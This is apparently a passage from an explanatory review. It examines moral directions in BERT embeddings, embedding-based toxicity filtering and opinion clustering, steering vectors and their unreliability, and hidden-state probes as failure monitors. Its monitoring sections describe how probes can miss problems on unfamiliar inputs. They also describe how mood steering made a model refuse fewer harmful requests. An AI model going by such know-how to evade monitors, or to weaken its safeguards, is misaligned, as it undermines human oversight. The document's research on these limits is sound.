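PCA receives no information about right and wrong, but it finds an axis between them because most of the chosen verbs are clearly good or clearly bad. When Schramowski and colleagues used three random sets of 64 common verbs instead, the correlations with human answers were 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. A moral axis can therefore emerge without such a selection, but it doesn't do so reliably. Among clearly good and bad verbs, the exact choice mattered little. A second list that shared no verbs with the first gave a direction that correlated with the original at 0.92.

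### Right and wrong, or pleasant and unpleasant

The way Jentzsch and colleagues chose the good and bad verbs suggests that the axis may partly measure pleasantness. They used an association test like that of Caliskan and colleagues, with positive words such as "rainbow" and "vacation" and negative words such as "cancer" and "vomit". The verbs closest to the positive words included "brunch", "picnic" and "nuzzle", and those closest to the negative words included "rot", "suppurate" and "miscount", though few people would consider verbs like "brunch" and "suppurate" moral terms.

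Across these verbs, the Moral Choice Machine's scores with BERT correlated at 0.88 with the scores on the association test. Schramowski and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the machine works, but it is also what one would expect if the machine measured pleasantness. (The correlation is higher than it would be for ordinary verbs, because the list contains only the two extremes.)

The individual scores in *BERT has a Moral Compass* show the same pattern. With the signs reversed so that higher is better, "greet my guests" scored 5.3 on the moral direction, "kill time" 2.3, "help old people" 1.8 and "be moral" only 0.6. "Eat dirt" scored −5.4, about the same as "steal other's work" and worse than "lie to my wife" at −3.6. "Travel to Germany" scored −3.0, slightly worse than travelling to North Korea. Schramowski and colleagues attribute this to the history recorded in Wikipedia.

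The correlation of nearly 0.8 with human answers could reflect the pleasantness of words rather than moral judgement, because most harmful actions have unpleasant names. A better test would use actions whose names are a poor guide to whether they are harmful, such as confessing to a crime and enjoying a stolen car. The pairs of similar statements partly do this, but many of them still differ in a word that hints at the answer. In one pair, a person hides either during a game of hide-and-seek or because someone is angry about their cheating.

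### Filtering what a language model writes

Pleasantness may be enough for the main use Schramowski and colleagues propose, which is to stop a language model from producing toxic text. They tested this on GPT-2. Before the model picks each token, a filter adds each of the most likely candidates to the text so far and scores the result with the moral direction. It then discards the candidates that bring the score below a threshold, but always keeps at least five. The filter does not change GPT-2's hidden states, unlike methods that change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to them.

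The test used 100,000 sentence openings, some of them already toxic. An automated tool, the Perspective API, rated how rude or disrespectful the completions were. The table shows the share of openings for which each method produced at least one toxic completion.

| Method | Toxic openings | Other openings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, usual settings | 87% | 47% |
| GPT-2, settings used with the filter | 71% | 29% |
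| List of banned words | 81% | 42% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 58% | 22% |
| PPLM (adjusts hidden states) | 49% | 17% |
| Moral direction, threshold 0 | 31% | 7% |

The filter itself accounts for the drop from 71 to 31 percent, and the changed settings account for the rest. The filter's reduction is still proportionally larger than the one PPLM achieved starting from 87 percent.

But removing unpleasant words can change what a text claims. In one prompt, the writer is 99 percent sure that "it was someone being an". With a strict threshold, GPT-2 continued with "angel in my life". Schramowski and colleagues expected even their loosest threshold to exclude subjects such as murder and rape, so such a filter could interfere with a news report or a warning about those crimes.

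### The same direction in five languages

BERT learned mostly from English books and Wikipedia. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, repeated the experiment in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German, using one multilingual model and a separate model for each language. They machine-translated the verbs and questions.

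Averaging the multilingual model's hidden states produced scores that mostly correlated poorly with human answers, between −0.30 and 0.10. Training the model to recognise whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another raised the correlations to between 0.74 for Czech and 0.86 for English and Chinese. The scores therefore depend on this later training as well as on the text the model first learned from.

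These high correlations don't show that the model learned Czech or Arabic norms. All five languages were compared with the same human answers from Schramowski and colleagues, who had no data specifically from Czech or Arabic speakers. The German and Chinese scores also matched the English ones more closely when all came from the multilingual model (0.95 and 0.94) than when they came from separate models (0.89 and 0.91), so English may have influenced the other languages. In another model, trained on sentences paired with their translations, the scores for the five languages were so similar that any cultural differences practically disappeared.

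Hämmerl and colleagues next scored film subtitles and inspected the translated pairs whose scores differed most. The multilingual model gave the German "Pures Gift" (pure poison) 0.65, probably because of the English word "gift". It gave "Ich erwürg dich!" 0.90, but the English translation, "I'll strangle you!", −0.62. The English "Traitors like you!" scored 0.72, perhaps because "like you" sounds friendly. Because they looked only at the largest differences, these examples show what kinds of mistakes occur but not how common they are.

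Finally, they gave the models a standard questionnaire about how much people value care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They had to reword many of the statements first, in some cases removing "not" or "never" and reversing the score. Even then, no model's pattern of values matched the average answers of human samples from the United States, Germany, the Czech Republic or China. Those samples came mainly from universities, so they are a poor guide to national culture.

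Work on newer language models has found similar problems. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) tested several models on moral dilemmas in different languages. The models' preferences varied with the language and sometimes differed strongly from people's. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) reviews this research and still lists cultural bias and inconsistency between languages among the open problems.

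### Describing norms and laying them down

A more basic objection is that no model should issue moral judgements, however well it matches the raters. Talat, Blix and colleagues made this argument about Delphi in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). Jiang and colleagues had trained Delphi, a language model, on everyday situations paired with people's judgements of them. Unlike the moral direction, Delphi learned from labelled examples, but most of the argument applies to both.

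Talat and colleagues first object that the training data mix different kinds of judgement. Delphi answered "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but not immoral. The word "should" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to a person's wishes, goals or obligations. The Moral Choice Machine has the same problem because it averages questions about politeness, permission and good behaviour. Interrupting a surgeon who is about to operate on the wrong leg may be impolite but is clearly right.

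Talat and colleagues also object to averaging people's judgements. They regard ethics as something that people work out through debate and dissent, a process that the average opinion at one moment can't replace. A model that gives one verdict has to resolve disagreements that a survey could report, and it usually does so in favour of the majority. The raters also weren't representative of humanity. Where the underlying datasets recorded who they were, most were white and lived in the United States. A model can't be held responsible for its verdicts, so it's unclear who would answer for a bad one. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), which examines the moral principles behind Delphi's answers, cites both the averaging and the lack of accountability as objections.

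In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes norms and doesn't prescribe them. Its answers rest on claims about what people think, such as "people think abandoning babies is bad". They accept that a common norm can be harmful, as when people considered it normal to smoke in enclosed spaces. Schramowski and colleagues similarly say that language models offer no view on what is actually right or wrong and shouldn't be used to give advice.

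The distinction is sound, but a description has to be accurate, and it has to be clear whom it describes. The moral direction's score of −0.6 for eating meat doesn't accurately describe either group of raters. A single number also hides disagreement, so a reader can't tell from a zero whether people are indifferent to an action or divided over it. The Darmstadt participants' score of 0.0 for eating meat means that they were evenly split, whereas Schramowski and colleagues read a model score near zero as neutral.

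The reply also covers only some uses, such as a researcher reporting the scores to describe a model. A developer who deletes every sentence that scores below a threshold is enforcing a norm, whatever the scores were meant to do.

### How experts group statements

Officials and researchers also use embeddings to sort political opinions, for instance by clustering responses to a public consultation. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether embeddings group statements as experts would.

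The researchers used three collections of statements: Danish practitioners' views on implementing AI responsibly, Danish local politicians' views on the future of welfare, and descriptions of how US federal agencies use AI. In each round, an expert arranged 20 statements on a flat surface, placing similar ones close together. One panel of six experts arranged the statements from the two Danish collections, and a different panel of six arranged the American ones.

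To compare two arrangements, Rystrøm and colleagues took three statements at a time and asked which of the second and third was closer to the first. If $P$ is the share of cases in which two arrangements agree, their score is

$$\alpha = 2P - 1$$

so 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They calculated it at several levels of strictness, leaving out more of the near ties each time, and averaged the results.

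The best of 32 text-embedding models agreed with experts less than the experts agreed with each other. The gap was 18.2 points on welfare, 26.9 on responsible AI and 16.1 on the federal uses of AI. These are points of $\alpha$ multiplied by 100, so the gaps in percentage agreement are half as large. On responsible AI, the experts agreed with each other in about 82 percent of cases, and the best model agreed with them in about 69 percent.

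The models also differed greatly from each other, with agreement scores from about −0.4 to 0.9. On the same scale, −0.4 would mean that two models gave the same answer in only 30 percent of cases. An analyst could therefore get different groups of opinions by choosing another model. General benchmarks were only a partial guide to that choice. The model that matched the experts best across the three collections ranked 14th on a standard set of Danish tests.

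The best model's errors on the Danish statements were systematic. The experts placed a complaint about heavy central regulation close to one about the slow revision of the Budget Law, because both are complaints that the same kind of rule holds back local government. The model placed the first complaint closer to a statement about social inequality. On responsible AI, the experts separated deliberate manipulation, bias inherited from history and the difficulty of checking facts, because these call for different policies, but the model grouped all three as harms from AI.

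Rystrøm and colleagues used small panels of very similar people. Five of the six Danish experts were from the same think tank, so they may share a way of reading policy that other people, let alone a model, wouldn't know. The gap might be smaller with a different panel. But an analyst at the think tank would still have clusters that don't reflect the distinctions that matter to the people using them.

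### Similar wording and similar opinions

On online deliberation platforms such as Polis, participants write short statements and vote on those of others. Nobody can vote on thousands of statements, so an organiser might use embeddings to predict which ones a participant would approve of. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) distinguish semantic similarity, where two statements say similar things, from preferential similarity, where the same people would endorse both.

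Cosine similarity predicts approval to some extent. Blair and colleagues sorted the statements by their similarity to what each participant had written. Approval was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for the most similar fifth than for the least similar fifth. But people who share an opinion often share its vocabulary, so the embeddings might mainly reflect wording.

To separate the two, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o write two versions of 875 participants' statements. One kept the opinion but changed the wording, and the other reversed the opinion but kept most of the wording. For example, one participant wanted something to be legal because religion has no place in politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" produced a statement whose cosine with the original was 0.87. A version that expressed the same opinion in other words had a lower cosine, 0.82.

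The table shows how often each method ranked two statements correctly, first on real votes from 11 deliberations and then on the rewritten statements. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Method | Real votes | Rewritten statements |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 8.2% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| E5-large | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| Sentence-T5-XL, retrained | 68.6% | 80.0% |
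| Sentence-T5-XL, adjusted with votes on the topic | 77.6% | 81.1% |

Blair and colleagues explain the failures by splitting each embedding into a part that carries the opinion and a part that carries everything else, such as style and wording. The difference between two statements' cosines is then

$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{opinion}} + \Delta_{\text{wording}}$$

A vector can contain the relevant information but give other information more weight, as in Cao's tests of negation, and reducing that other weight can restore the correct ranking. Blair and colleagues do this by retraining the model on synthetic examples in which the wording favours the wrong statement, so the model can reduce its loss by relying less on wording. They stop training early because continuing would teach the model to prefer statements that are worded differently.

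Blair and colleagues suggest that the models' success on real votes comes "almost entirely" from features such as wording. This goes too far. The rewritten statements were designed to make wording as misleading as possible, so the low scores show that wording can outweigh opinion, not that the opinion part contributes nothing. Their last method supports this reading, because it leaves the model unchanged and only learns from votes which combinations of coordinates to use. It then predicts approval by distance:

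$$U = -\lVert L^{\top}a - L^{\top}x \rVert^2$$

Here $a$ is the embedding of the participant's own statement, $x$ is the embedding of another statement, and $L^{\top}$ reduces both to 20 numbers. This method needed about 50 comparisons from a topic to overtake the retrained model. The original embeddings must therefore have contained the information about opinion, but the ordinary cosine gave it too little weight.

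### What to leave to people

Suppose a city receives 5,000 comments on a plan to close a street to cars. Embeddings can help staff group comments about deliveries or bus routes, and show each participant a range of views to vote on. Staff shouldn't treat the size of a cluster as a measure of support, because "close the street" and "don't close the street" may well be in the same cluster. If the city has real votes on some of the comments, it can use them to adjust the embeddings and check the predictions. But even the best method in Blair and colleagues' comparison put more than a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order, and they advise against basing binding decisions on such predictions.

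Moral scores can help a moderator decide which messages to read first, or show a researcher how different collections of text portray the same action. They can't determine whether an action is right or whose norms should apply, so a person has to decide and take responsibility for the decision.

A phrase describing a machine's action may omit facts that determine whether the action is harmful. "Open valve 4" has no unpleasant words, so a moral direction would probably score it as harmless whether or not the pump was running. Better agreement with human raters wouldn't solve this, because raters who saw only the phrase couldn't know about the pump either.

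## Steering and monitoring language models with hidden-state directions

The filter that Schramowski and colleagues built around the moral direction scored GPT-2's text without changing its hidden states. Developers can also add a vector to a model's hidden states while it runs, and the right vector can make the model more agreeable or more cautious without retraining. A monitor can read the hidden states and warn that the model is about to produce a bad output.

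### Making a steering vector

The simplest recipe is to subtract the hidden states of two contrasting texts. In 2023 Turner and colleagues made a steering vector in this way from "Love" and "Hate". Contrastive Activation Addition, which Panickssery and colleagues introduced later that year, averages the difference over hundreds of pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

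Here $h_i^{+}$ is the hidden state for a text that shows the behaviour, and $h_i^{-}$ is the one for a matching text that doesn't. One standard test question offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, with the answers labelled A and B. To make a vector for impatience, a program appends the letter of the impatient answer to the question and records the hidden state at that letter in one of the model's middle layers. It then does the same with the letter of the patient answer.

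In an invented space with two dimensions, let the first coordinate record impatience and the second record the letter:

| | Impatient answer | Patient answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient answer is A | (3, 2) | (1, −2) | (2, 4) |
| Impatient answer is B | (3, −2) | (1, 2) | (2, −4) |

The letters cancel in the average, which leaves $v$ = (2, 0). To steer the model, the program adds a multiple of this vector to the hidden state while the model works on its answer:

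$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a state of (1, 1) becomes (3, 1), and the remaining layers process it as if the earlier layers had produced it. With $\alpha = -1$, the original state becomes (−1, 1), which should make the model more patient.

### One direction for every input

The method assumes that a behaviour corresponds to a single direction, and that moving along it has the same kind of effect whatever the model is reading. Let $m(h)$ be how strongly the model prefers the impatient answer when its hidden state is $h$. For a small step,

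$$m(h + \alpha v) - m(h) \approx \alpha\, v \cdot g(h)$$

where $g(h)$ is the direction in which the preference rises fastest from that state. Steering works on every input only if $v \cdot g(h)$ is always positive. If $g$ is (1, 0.5) for one question, the product is 2 and the model becomes more impatient. If it is (−0.5, 1) for another question, the product is −1 and the same vector makes the model more patient.

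The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions. In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) distinguishes a weak version, that this holds for some concepts, from a strong version, that it holds for nearly all of them. He considers the strong version almost certainly false for language models. In one counterexample he cites, small networks represented entirely different categories at different distances along the same axis, so moving further along it didn't produce more of the same concept. The weak version has much better support, including experiments in which a single direction controlled whether a model refused a request. It is difficult for developers to find out whether the behaviour they care about is represented this way.

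### Inputs pushed the wrong way

Early papers on steering mostly reported average effects. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues say they were the first to report how much the effect varies between inputs. They tested Contrastive Activation Addition on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat with 40 sets of questions. Most of the questions came from a collection that a language model wrote to test for traits such as impatience, political views and willingness to accept correction.

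To measure the model's preference, Tan and colleagues took the difference between its raw scores (logits) for the two answers:

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{matching answer}) - \text{logit}(\text{other answer})$$

An increase of 1 in $m$ multiplies the odds of the matching answer over the other one by about 2.7. A straight line was fitted to the values of $m$ at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

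For every behaviour, some inputs had negative slopes. For several behaviours, almost half of them did, which is very poor because a random vector would also be expected to push about half of the inputs the wrong way. An average can easily hide this. If two thirds of the inputs move by +2 and one third by −1, the average is still +1.

Some of the variation came from the question format. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter went with the matching answer, so the vector shouldn't have favoured either letter. Yet the models were easier to steer towards A for some behaviours and towards B for others. As the invented example shows, this can happen because balancing the letters removes them from $v$ but doesn't affect $g(h)$, which depends on how the later layers respond to each question. The letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation between inputs for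 some behaviours, but most of it remained unexplained for others.

Developers also need a vector to work under prompts other than the ones that produced it. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompt were mostly still easy to steer under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, though the effects were weaker on average. The vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both. This is a drawback because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

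Largely the same behaviours were easy to steer in both models (a rank correlation of 0.77), although the models differ in size, design and training data. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The similarity could also come from the models themselves, since both were trained on large amounts of human text and may represent the same behaviours in similar ways.

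### What the training examples foretell

Braun looked for properties of the training examples that predict whether a vector will work. He used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 of the behaviours, made each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering had the wrong effect on about a third of all the questions, from 3 percent for the best behaviour to 50 percent for the worst.

One useful predictor was directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. In the invented example, the differences (2, 4) and (2, −4) both have a cosine of 0.45 with (2, 0). Steering had larger effects on behaviours with higher agreement and pushed fewer of their inputs the wrong way. The rank correlations were statistically significant, but with 36 behaviours a correlation of about 0.33 is enough for significance, so agreement may still predict the effect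 on a particular behaviour poorly.

Braun's measurements of length give an idea of how much agreement there was. Writing $\Delta_i$ for the difference in pair $i$ and $\theta_i$ for its angle to the steering vector,

$$|v| = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i| \cos\theta_i$$

The differences within a behaviour were of fairly similar length, so their average cosine with $v$ is roughly the length of $v$ divided by the typical length of a difference. For the least steerable behaviours, the differences were more than four times as long as $v$, which implies an average cosine below 0.25. For the most steerable, they were about twice as long as $v$, which implies an average cosine of about 0.5, so even these steering vectors pointed about 60 degrees away from a typical difference.

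The other predictor was how well the two groups of hidden states separate along the line through their averages. Braun measured this with the discriminability index,

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_{+} - \mu_{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_{+}^2 + \sigma_{-}^2)}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of each group's positions on the line. If the positions follow bell curves of equal width, a $d'$ of 4 puts only about 2 percent of each group on the wrong side of the midpoint, while a $d'$ of 1 puts 31 percent there. Higher values also went with larger effects and fewer failures. Braun notes that these are correlations, and that both predictors may simply be symptoms of whether the model represents the behaviour as a direction at all.

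An experiment in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) suggests that agreement alone isn't enough. It compared vectors made with seven kinds of training prompt. Some used the bare questions with an answer attached, and others added instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The cosine similarity between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on the prompts, yet no kind of prompt clearly produced better steering than the rest.

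According to Braun's thesis, adding instructions or worked examples made the differences between positive and negative examples agree much more closely in direction. With instructions and no attached answer, ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500. This is to be expected, because every positive example then begins with one fixed instruction and every negative example with another, so all the differences share whatever distinguishes the two instructions. The vectors became more stable but didn't steer any better. Directional agreement can therefore help a developer compare behaviours, but it's a poor way to choose between methods of building a vector for the same behaviour.

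The seven recipes also tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, but not on the same inputs. For some pairs, the effects on individual inputs were negatively correlated. Replacing one vector with another that has the same average effect could therefore change which users get the opposite of what the developer intended.

### Where the straight line fails

Braun concludes that behaviours that are hard to steer reliably have representations too complicated for a single added vector. A more flexible method could move each hidden state by a different amount and in a different direction, for instance by multiplying it by a matrix. It would have to learn many more numbers from the same few hundred examples, so it may fit them closely but fail on new ones. Braun didn't test whether such a method would steer these behaviours better.

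A representation can be linear even if the two groups separate poorly along the line between their averages. Suppose the matching answers have hidden states $(t+1,\, t)$ and the others $(t-1,\, t)$, where $t$ depends on the question and ranges from −5 to 5. Every pair differs by exactly (2, 0), so directional agreement is perfect. The groups overlap heavily along the first coordinate, where a value of 2, for example, could belong to either. But subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives 1 for every matching answer and −1 for every other one, so a straight boundary separates them completely.

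Braun found something similar in Llama. For a behaviour that was hard to steer, the groups overlapped along the line between their averages, but linear discriminant analysis, which also accounts for the groups' shapes, found a direction that separated them fully. This evidence is weaker than it looks because he fitted the direction to 1,000 hidden states with 4,096 dimensions each and measured the separation on those same states. With more dimensions than points, a flat boundary can nearly always separate any two groups, even if the labels are random. A control task with shuffled labels, or a test on new questions, would show how much of the separation is real.

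### Reading a state and changing it

Even a probe that works perfectly on new questions may detect information the model doesn't use. Suppose a model's hidden state is (1, 1) when it is about to refuse a request and (−1, −1) when it is about to comply, but the later layers use only the first coordinate. A probe that reads the second coordinate classifies both states correctly. Adding (0, −2) to the refusing state gives (1, −1), which the probe classifies as compliance, but the model still refuses because the first coordinate hasn't changed.

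To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers must change the hidden state along it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Neither outcome is conclusive. If the behaviour stays the same, the model may hold the same information in other coordinates, as Klein and colleagues' Dutch model did with gender. If the behaviour changes, a large change may have produced a state that never occurs in normal operation, causing the later layers to malfunction; steering at high strength makes a model's writing worse.

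Monitoring a language model is easier than steering it, as long as the problem and the direction used to detect it continue to occur together. Monitoring can use any direction that reliably accompanies the problem, just as a barometer can help predict storms without causing them, whereas steering requires a direction that the model uses.

### Warnings from inside a robot

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, built a monitor of this kind for robots controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each step, their probe, VLA-TuG, takes 6,144 numbers from inside the model and estimates whether the robot is about to fail. The probe is a small recurrent neural network that keeps track of earlier steps, so it can detect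 patterns that no single direction could represent.

The probe has to detect a coming failure while there's still time to stop. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore cut off each failed attempt in the training data at the moment things went wrong. Including what came afterwards, such as a bowl already on the floor, would teach the probe to recognise failures that have already happened. They used Gemini, a language model, to mark when each failure began in the videos, so the results depend partly on Gemini's labels.

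The table gives the probe's early-warning scores. Each score is the average percentage of failures the probe caught in time as the false-alarm rate ranged from 0 to 40 percent, so alarms unrelated to failure would score about 20. The last column gives the best score among the other methods on new tasks.

| Test | Familiar tasks | New tasks | Best other method, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 model | 75.1 | 47.9 | 40.2 |
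| Simulation, GR00T model | 70.5 | 47.4 | 51.2 |
| Larger simulation, new tasks | 67.9 | 40.2 | 42.3 |
| Larger simulation, new combinations | 67.0 | 47.0 | 46.2 |
| Larger simulation, new skills | 67.8 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Real robot | 47.6 | 25.8 | 25.1 |

In simulation, the warnings remained clearly useful on new tasks, including some that required a skill missing from the training data, such as pushing a button. The hidden states must therefore contain some signs of trouble that different tasks share. On the real robot, the probe did well above chance on familiar tasks but only slightly better than chance on new ones, and this last result is imprecise because there were only eight real tasks.

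Performance on familiar tasks was a bad guide to performance on new ones, so a developer who tested only on familiar tasks would have picked the wrong method. One of the simpler methods checks whether a hidden state is closer to those from failed attempts or to those from successful ones, using a distance that accounts for how the coordinates vary together. In the test that included new skills, it beat VLA-TuG on familiar tasks by 71.2 to 67.8, but on new skills it scored 15.9, worse than random alarms would. It had apparently learned what failure looks like in particular tasks, which was little help once the task changed.

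### False-alarm rates on new inputs

A developer also has to choose the score that triggers the alarm. Podolinsky and colleagues set this threshold with a statistical method designed to guarantee both a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum rate of timely warnings. If the data don't support both guarantees, the method gives no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs for most targets.

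When the new method set a threshold, both rates met their targets on familiar tasks every time. On new tasks, the false-alarm rate stayed within its target in 40 to 86 percent of those runs, depending on the target, compared with at most 21 percent for earlier methods. This comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the earlier methods set a threshold in all 14 runs, including those where the new method did not. The guarantee assumes that new attempts resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and a new task breaks this assumption.

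How much an alarm means depends on how common failures are. If $\pi$ is the share of attempts that fail, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR is the share of failures that set off the alarm and FPR the share of successes that do. Take a probe with a TPR of 60 percent and an FPR of 20 percent. If half of all attempts fail, 75 percent of its alarms are genuine. If only one in 20 fails, 14 percent are. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 58 to 71 percent of their probe's alarms should be genuine, but a robot that fails less often than theirs would have a lower figure.

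The problem is much worse for a language model in public use, where the conversations a safety monitor is meant to detect may be extremely rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a probe flags 99 percent of these and 1 percent of the rest. Only about one in 100 flagged conversations would be dangerous. People could still review them, but blocking them all automatically would mostly affect innocent users.

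A language-model probe can also fail on new kinds of input without any obvious sign. Sahoo and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier that was a probe on hidden states, and it still made confident predictions after added noise had reduced its accuracy to chance. A probe trained on English requests for weapons might similarly miss the same requests in another language or inside computer code. To find out, a developer has to exclude a whole language or type of request from training and test on it afterwards, as Podolinsky and colleagues did with skills. Holding out a random sample of the English requests would test the probe only on familiar inputs.

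### What to measure before relying on a direction

Before using a steering vector, a developer should run the model with and without it on several hundred inputs from the intended use and count how often the vector shifts the output the wrong way. The developer should also break this count down by anything that might matter, such as the language or the system prompt. A random vector of the same length is a good comparison because it shows how much change comes from disturbing the model at all.

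The test should also cover behaviours that nobody meant to change. Braun cites Zou and colleagues' finding that steering a model towards a positive mood made it refuse fewer harmful requests. A company that only wanted a more cheerful assistant could weaken the assistant's safeguards without noticing.

Published figures can't replace these tests. The steering results here come from multiple-choice questions and from models released in 2024 or earlier. They don't show what happens over a long written answer, where a small steering change affects every word and each word affects the next. Current models may also represent some behaviours more or less regularly than the models tested.

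A probe's developer needs to know how often it misses problems and raises false alarms on kinds of input absent from training, and to estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. Suppose a plant's robot has a probe trained on failed attempts to open valves. Before the plant relies on the probe for pumps, someone has to test it on pumps, including attempts that fail. If the probe misses too many of those failures, the plant can't treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that the robot is safe to continue.
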